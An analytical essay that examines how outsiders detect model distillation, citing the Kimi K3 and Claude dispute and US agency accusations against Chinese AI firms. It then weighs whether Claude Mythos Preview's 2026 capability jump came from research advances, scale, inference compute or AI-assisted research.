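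### How outsiders look for a teacher

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and users soon noticed that the model sometimes called itself Claude. The Russian news report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, from The Insider, says that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found a significant share of such answers in a statistical analysis.

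Self-identification is easy to detect but can mislead. Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim, fellows at the AI safety research program MATS, tested whether Claude's name changed how the Chinese models behaved, according to SoylentNews. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 normally gave uncensored answers to 17% of questions on topics sensitive in China, but to 85% when told it was Claude. The name made little difference to Kimi K3's censorship. K3 also stopped calling itself Claude unprompted after July 20, so the sign can disappear within days. Berczi and Kim concluded that Claude's self-concept was embedded in the models' weights, but that this was "not proof of a distillation".

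A model can also learn from a stronger one through web pages. People publish chatbot answers on forums, in code repositories and on websites, and developers collect these pages for pretraining. A model trained on them can pick up a chatbot's name, characteristic phrases and some of its skills, even if its developer never queried the chatbot. Guo and colleagues say they did not deliberately include synthetic data in the pretraining of R1's base model, but they found that some web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

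A sign of distillation is stronger evidence when it is rarer in models that had no teacher. Suppose 90% of distilled models use a certain phrase, and an analyst starts with a 50% estimate that the model was distilled. If 2% of other models use the phrase, finding it raises the estimate to 98%. If web data has spread the phrase to 30% of other models, the estimate rises only to 75%.

A stronger approach is to compare several possible teachers. The analyst asks the teachers and the suspected student the same questions, records features such as sentence patterns and the order of steps, and measures which teacher the student most resembles. Rare shared mistakes are better evidence than style. The analyst also needs control models that probably did not learn from the suspected teacher, because models that solve the same kinds of problem can end up with similar habits.

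The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* describes a comparison of this kind. Researchers gave open-weight models the first few words of closed models' hidden reasoning and examined how they continued it. On certain prompts, Kimi K3's text was strikingly similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Thinking Machines' Inkling did not show this similarity to Claude. Ordinary web data is a less convincing explanation here, because hidden reasoning should be much rarer on the web than finished answers, and the other two models presumably also learned from recent web text. But K3 could have learned the style from another model that had learned from Claude. The researchers said their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

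Public weights allow a much more reliable test, but it detects whether one model was built from another's weights. Two networks that start from different random weights end up with unrelated ones, even if they have the same design and data. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a close match across many layers shows that two models share an ancestor. The test has to account for the possibility that a developer reordered the network's units to hide the match. Distillation through written answers transfers no weights, so the test would miss it. The distilled Qwen model would match its Qwen base and show no relation to R1, although it learned to reason from R1's answers. The release of K3's weights therefore could not settle whether Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers.

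Analysts also look for weak results on new tasks, on the theory that a student model copies its teacher's answers without learning the ability behind them. R1 does not fit this pattern well. On AIME 2024, it scored 79.8% and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%. On 15 questions from AIME 2025, which appeared after R1's training, R1 scored 75% and o1 scored 80%, a difference of less than one question. Even a bigger drop would be hard to interpret, because contamination or heavy preparation for a benchmark would also produce one.

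Guo and colleagues also tried their method on Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model released before o1. After reinforcement learning it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's post-trained version. On AIME 2025 the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. Like the gains on Llama 3.1, these results show that the method works without o1's outputs, but they don't show that DeepSeek reached 80% without them.

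The companies that run the teacher models have account records that outsiders can't see. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs to look for in these records, such as round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that act together. The records can show that someone collected answers on a large scale, but not which answers were used to train a model or how much they improved it.

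### The dispute over Chinese models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges. According to The Insider, Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot, about four times the number of samples in R1's distillation set. After Moonshot released K3, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said that the company had used Anthropic's Fable to develop it. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

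On September 8, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

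Billions of tokens would be a tiny part of a pretraining set, but they are enough for distillation. R1's 800,000 samples would come to 4 billion tokens if they averaged 5,000 tokens each. The volume makes a real effect plausible, but it isn't enough to estimate the effect's size.

According to the advisory, DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But most of them, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after the original R1, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The list also omits o1, the obvious teacher for the original R1. GPT-4o is listed and was available in time, but it scored only 9.3% on AIME 2024, so it is a poor explanation for R1's 79.8%.

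NSA, CISA and FBI also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. The answers could have been cheap to buy. Even at the $50 per million output tokens that OpenAI now charges for Astra, 4 billion tokens would cost $200,000. Developing the teacher model cost much more, but an American company had already paid for that.

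China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless the next day. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry argued that distillation is a neutral, commonly used technique and that American developers have themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry was answering the charge of wrongdoing, but if distillation is that common, it is a more likely cause of any given model's gains. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions for AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

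Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents for a November report, published by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. The documents show that distillation from American models has become a normal industrial practice. In one early example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither account included an estimate of how many points or months Chinese models gained from distillation.

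K3 is a useful case because it had reasons to improve besides distillation. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open-weight model released up to then. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi thinks that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3's gains but explains nowhere near all of them, and that K3's size explains many. He also notes that K3's preliminary, unofficial ECI was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, so by that measure there was no jump to explain. That doesn't rule out a contribution from distillation, since earlier models on the same line may have benefited from it too.

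In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras. They find that in each era open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the first leading closed model. They attribute this both to distillation and to rivals working out the leader's methods. Three eras allow only two comparisons, and the timing can't show how much each cause contributed.

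Moonshot or DeepSeek could measure the effect by training a second copy of a model from the same base and with the same compute, but with other data in place of the teacher's answers. Outsiders can't run that comparison on the companies' actual training data.

### Public teachers and unreleased ones

Distillation from public models can't readily explain a new record on every test, because no public model had scored that high. But a distilled model can surpass the model it learned from in several ways, so US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent overstated the limit in September, when AP quoted him as saying that Chinese companies that distill American models "can never get ahead of us".

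A developer can have the teacher attempt each problem many times and keep only the correct solutions. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems on a typical attempt, but 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. A student that learned from the successes could become more reliable than R1. Reinforcement learning after distillation can improve the student further. Busbridge and colleagues also found that some students predicted text better than their teachers without either technique.

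A student can also combine the strengths of several teachers. Suppose one public model scores 90% in mathematics and 70% in programming, and another scores 70% and 90%, so each averages 80%. A student that matched the better teacher in each subject would raise the record average by 10 points, to 90%, without setting a record in either subject. An analyst should therefore check the separate benchmarks after a jump on a combined index. If the new model beats every public model by a wide margin on most of them, distillation from public models is unlikely to be the main cause.

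None of this limits a developer that distills from its own unreleased model. If the teacher is better than anything on the market, a much smaller student can be too. The developer can also use the teacher's full probabilities and complete reasoning, and can spread the teacher's cost over a family of products. Outsiders would see a small, cheap model make a jump, with no sign of the large training run behind it. This is why the relation between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview matters. Outsiders also can't tell from the student's jump whether the teacher improved through a better method or more compute.

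Factual recall depends heavily on a network's size, so it can partly test whether a small model learned from a stronger one. A large gain in mathematics and programming with little change in recall would be consistent with distillation. Reinforcement learning on the small model alone could produce the same pattern, so an outsider would still need the developer to disclose whether a stronger model was used.

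## What caused the jump of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By Anthropic's own measure, the model arrived about five months earlier than the trend in earlier Claude models predicted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested the model, attributes the jump to human research, while some outside analysts attribute it to the model's size.

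### Anthropic's index and its slope ratio

Anthropic measures the trend with the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its own version of Epoch AI's combined capability score, the ECI. The AECI uses the same fitting method as the ECI but different data. Most of its roughly 300 models come from Epoch's public dataset, while most of its hundreds of benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Few models have scores on both public and internal benchmarks, so the two sets of data are only weakly linked, and Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores.

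To look for acceleration, Anthropic plotted scores over time for only the Claude models that set a new company record. It fitted one straight line before a chosen model and another after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio. Anthropic placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

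The ratios differ so much because they are based on very few data points. Anthropic's line through Opus 4.6 uses eight models. If the break is at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only newer model, so its score and announcement date alone determine the later slope. The date is partly a business decision. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, six weeks before the announcement.

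The estimated speed-up depends strongly on the release date. On Anthropic's later figures, the old line rises by 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview lies 5.8 points above it. If Opus 4.6 was on the line, Mythos Preview gained about 8.1 points in the 61 days between the two releases, a rate of 48 points a year, or 3.6 times the old one. If Anthropic had waited another month, the same score would have put the rate at only 2.4 times the old one. The distance above the line would have changed much less, from 5.8 points to 4.7, so it is the better measure of the jump.

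Anthropic tested the ratio by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. Anthropic calls the ratio relatively stable in one place but says elsewhere that the size of the bend varies significantly with the data and method, so the upward bend is better established than its steepness.

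### Chance, benchmark choice and inference compute

Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic later put the model at 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. Even the bottom of that interval is about 3 points above the old line.

The interval is probably too narrow, though. Anthropic calculated it by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These sets overlap heavily, so if the benchmarks are independent, the refits vary only about half as much as fits to entirely new sets would. Doubling the margin to correct for this would put the bottom of the interval almost on the old line.

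Luck became a poor explanation once later models in the same class also scored above the line. Biased benchmark selection is harder to rule out, because all of these scores come from the same kinds of internal tests. Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable set could make the jump look bigger or smaller. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the company may also optimize its models more for its internal tests than for public ones. It mentions that the writer Ramez Naam tried to convert the scores to the public scale and got a less impressive jump. But Naam had Claude do the conversion, and at least one older model's score did not match the public figure.

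Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. The old trend line covers only Claude models, so if Anthropic had been spending less on training than other companies, a training run of the usual size for the industry would look like a jump on Anthropic's chart.

A bigger gap in the analysis is that it does not control for inference compute. For each model, Anthropic uses the score from whichever thinking and effort setting gives the highest AECI. If the best setting for Mythos Preview used more tokens than the best one for Opus 4.6, some of the 8 points came from longer answers. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview's results on hacking tasks were still improving when it reached their token limit, so a larger budget would probably have raised them. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also favors whichever model has more settings to choose from. A comparison at equal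 token budgets would avoid both problems, but Anthropic has not published one.

The harness, the software around the model, made a large difference on at least one internal task, which asks a model to speed up low-level code. In the standard harness, Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster and Mythos Preview made it 399 times faster. In an experimental harness, Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster. Changing the harness therefore helped slightly more than changing the model, but an analyst who compared only the standard results would have credited the whole gain to the new model.

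Controlling the test conditions can also widen a gain. In another task, models try to speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic discovered that past runs had used different processors. When it repeated the test on identical machines, Opus 4.6 achieved a 31-fold speedup and Mythos Preview 61-fold, a wider gap than in the original runs.

### The case for a research advance

Anthropic says it can trace the gains it has identified to specific advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that they made these advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. It calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive.

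These people know what they changed, which no outsider does, so their testimony deserves some weight. But the interviews were about whether AI had helped, and the answer "human research" doesn't show how many of the 8 points came from a new method and how many from a larger run. Anthropic also limits the claim to gains "we can identify", so there may be others.

Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. Its safety policy sets a threshold for models that dramatically accelerate AI research, and crossing it brings further obligations, so it is convenient for the company to credit people with the jump. Researchers may also overrate the importance of their own work. But Anthropic volunteered that it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model, and a company that only wanted to reassure people would probably have left that out.

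A sincere account can still be wrong, as ARC Prize's tests of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model showed. Anthropic could run a similar ablation by training a smaller model without the advance, but it has not said whether it has done so.

Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail. METR and Epoch AI tested the model before its release, and Anthropic says it took their findings into account. But the system card includes no statement from either organization on whether the research advance caused the jump. A published conclusion from a reviewer who had seen the training records would be much stronger evidence than the interviews, even if the method stayed secret.

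Even if there was a research advance, scale may also have contributed to the jump. The discovery may have been a way to train a bigger network successfully, or a method whose benefit grows with compute. The researchers could then truthfully credit the jump to their idea, even though it would have achieved little in a training run the size of the previous one.

### The case for scale

Leaked information described Mythos Preview as the start of a new tier of Claude models, larger than the Opus models, previously Anthropic's largest. The price fit that description, since partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6.

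A model's price gives only a rough first estimate of its size. As in the earlier example with GPT-6 Astra, we assume that ten times more training compute adds 8 points. Developers often increase the training data along with the number of weights.

| Assumed change from Opus 4.6 | Training compute | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the weights, same data | 2 times | 2.4 points |
| Twice the weights, twice the data | 4 times | 4.8 points |
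| Five times the weights, same data | 5 times | 5.6 points |
| Five times the weights, five times the data | 25 times | 11.2 points |

The actual gain was about 8 points, so scale could account for less than a third of it or for more than all of it. The number of points that ten times more compute adds on Anthropic's index is unknown.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Mythos Preview took about 10^27 operations to train. How much of the gain this explains depends on the figure for Opus 4.6. Under the same assumption, the larger run would explain the whole gain if Opus 4.6 used 10^26 operations, but only 2.4 points if it used half as much as Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* adds that 10^27 is roughly on Epoch AI's long-run trend for the industry's largest training runs. The run was ordinary by that standard, though it may still have been unusually large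 for Anthropic.

Later prices make price look like weaker evidence of a model's size. Anthropic next sold a model in two versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said at launch that both use the same underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards and is open to the public. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That was 60% less than Mythos Preview and only twice the price of Opus 4.6, even though Fable 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview. By November, version 5.2 cost $8 and $40, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

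The price may have dropped because Anthropic made the newer models smaller, in which case reaching this level did not require a network five times the size of Opus. Or Anthropic may have kept the size the same and cut its profit margin or running costs, in which case the original price was weak evidence of size. The original price was also unlikely to be close to cost, because the preview was limited to a few partners and no competitor offered anything similar.

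### The evidence from later models

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview was announced and scored about 1.0 point above the old trend line, which is within the margin of error. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi took this as evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it could use its extra size. The reasoning is sound but limited. If Anthropic had found a method that improved every model it was applied to, a new Opus should have benefited too. If the cause was size, a model in the smaller tier should have stayed on the line.

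But Anthropic may have finished most of Opus 4.7's training before the new method was ready. If the advance was in pretraining and Opus 4.7 used an older base model, post-training could not have added it. The method might also depend on scale and have helped little in a model the size of Opus. And if Opus 4.7 learned partly from the outputs of Mythos Preview, it might have fallen below the trend without them.

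Timing is a weaker explanation for Opus 4.8, which did not move the frontier either and stayed on the old trend line. Anthropic published the Opus 4.8 system card in May 2026, three months after staff had begun using Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 may still have used an older base model, or the method may depend on scale.

The next models were above the line.

| Model | AECI at release | How Anthropic read the trend |
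|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 | About as far above the old line as Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 (July) | 162.1 | Above the old line, the first Opus model to be so |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 162.0 | A one-time upward shift of the whole line |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | not given here | A steeper slope instead of a one-time shift |

Anthropic refits the whole index for each release, so these scores are not exactly comparable. In the September refit, for example, Mythos 5 fell to 159.5 and Opus 5 to 160.7. All the differences are well within the error bars.

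Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview, which is about nine weeks of progress at the old rate. If Mythos Preview had begun a compounding acceleration, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend line than Mythos Preview was. It was a similar distance above the line, so the trend seems to have moved up once and then continued at its former pace. A single increase in model size would explain this pattern, but so would a single improvement in method.

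Opus 5 is more informative about the cause. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that it was statistically level with Mythos 5, although it is in the smaller Opus class. If Mythos Preview owed its lead only to size, a smaller model should not have caught up within four months. The result makes more sense if Anthropic had an improvement that it could also apply to a smaller model, perhaps one that had to wait for a new base model.

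The comparison has two weaknesses. First, "Opus class" is a product label, and Anthropic has not disclosed whether Opus 5 is the same size as Opus 4.8. Second, Opus 5 may have learned from a Mythos model. Anthropic says it trained Opus 5 partly on synthetic data from other models but does not name them. If one of them was a Mythos model, distillation could explain the score without any new method.

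With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview's jump had been "a one-time event" and had not permanently raised the pace of progress. Less than three months later, it changed its mind. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the company's newer assessment that the trend is "now better modeled by a change of slope". Anthropic estimates that the new pace is 1.88 times the old one, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28.

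A one-time shift and a steeper slope are hard to tell apart at first. After a shift, models stay at the same distance from the old line. If the slope instead rises to 1.88 times its old value, the distance grows by about 1 point a month. That would add up to 5 points between April and September, little more than half the length of a single model's error bar. Zvi thinks the true errors are much smaller than the official ones. Even so, a conclusion that one new model can reverse is weak evidence about what happened in April.

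If the slope did change, the cause continued to have an effect after Mythos Preview. A single increase in model size cannot change the slope by itself. Anthropic would have needed compute that kept growing faster than before, a series of better methods, or help from AI in finding such methods.

### Had AI sped up the research?

AI models could have helped researchers find a method or prepare a larger run, so knowing whether AI helped would not settle whether method or scale caused the jump. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace of progress. First, the researchers it interviewed credited people with the gains. Second, any AI help behind the jump had to come from earlier, weaker models, not Mythos Preview itself. Third, staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculates that doubling overall progress would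 take roughly ten times that effect, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Fourth, when Anthropic investigated early claims that the model had made major discoveries alone, it found that the contributions were smaller than claimed or different in kind.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the calculation. Greenblatt estimates that research speed grows as

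(speed of staff)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45,

and that better algorithms supply two-thirds of AI progress. If staff worked four times as fast with the same compute, algorithmic research would go about 2.15 times as fast, and overall progress about 1.75 times. A speedup of 5.3 times would be enough to double it, far below the 40 times that Anthropic's estimate implies. He also considers the argument about weaker models to be backward, since if weak models had already caused a large acceleration, stronger ones should cause an even larger one.

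That objection matters less for the cause of this jump than for forecasts. Greenblatt doubts that staff were four times as productive, and METR also suspects that staff overestimated their productivity. He estimates about 1.55 times, which would make overall progress about 18% faster by his formula. The old trend adds 6.8 points over six months, so an 18% speedup would add another 1.2 points, about a fifth of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend line. This is probably an overestimate, because the models available while Anthropic was building Mythos Preview were weaker, and the old trend already included some of their help.

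By November, METR's inside study had put the speedup at about 1.9 times, and Anthropic had disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its own threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This makes AI help a more credible cause of recent progress, but it is not evidence that AI caused the April jump.

### Weighing the explanations

Many of the facts about Mythos Preview are almost equally likely whether a better method or a larger run caused the jump, so they give little reason to favor either explanation.

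| Observation | What it favors |
|---|---|
| Staff credited research advances | Better method, slightly, since most developers would say this |
| New tier at five times the price | Larger run, but less so after the price cuts |
| Greenblatt's guess of 10^27 operations | Neither, without a figure for Opus 4.6 |
| Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on the old line | Larger run, over a method that works at any size and was ready to use |
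| Opus 5 level with Mythos 5 | Better method or distillation, over size alone |
| Mythos 5 still above the old line | A real jump over a lucky score, but neither method nor scale |
| Steeper slope by November | A continuing cause, over any single change |

The results of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 do not fit the explanation that a better method quickly improved models of every size. If the jump came from size alone, Opus 5's results are also hard to explain, unless Opus 5 was also much larger than its predecessors or learned from a Mythos model.

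Two accounts that combine causes fit better. Anthropic may have found a better way to pretrain models, used it first in an unusually large run, and brought it to the Opus tier when it next trained a base model there. Or the larger run may have produced most of the gain, which distillation then passed on to Opus 5. Both are consistent with the interviews, the prices and the order of the releases. The first seems only somewhat more likely, because it also gives a substantial role to the research advance that Anthropic described. Longer answers could account for part of the jump in either case.

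Anthropic could narrow down the cause of the jump without publishing the method. If it disclosed the ratio of Mythos Preview's training compute to that of Opus 4.6, others could put an upper limit on how much of the jump scale could explain. Disclosing whether Opus 5 was trained on the outputs of a Mythos model would do the most to distinguish between the two combined accounts.
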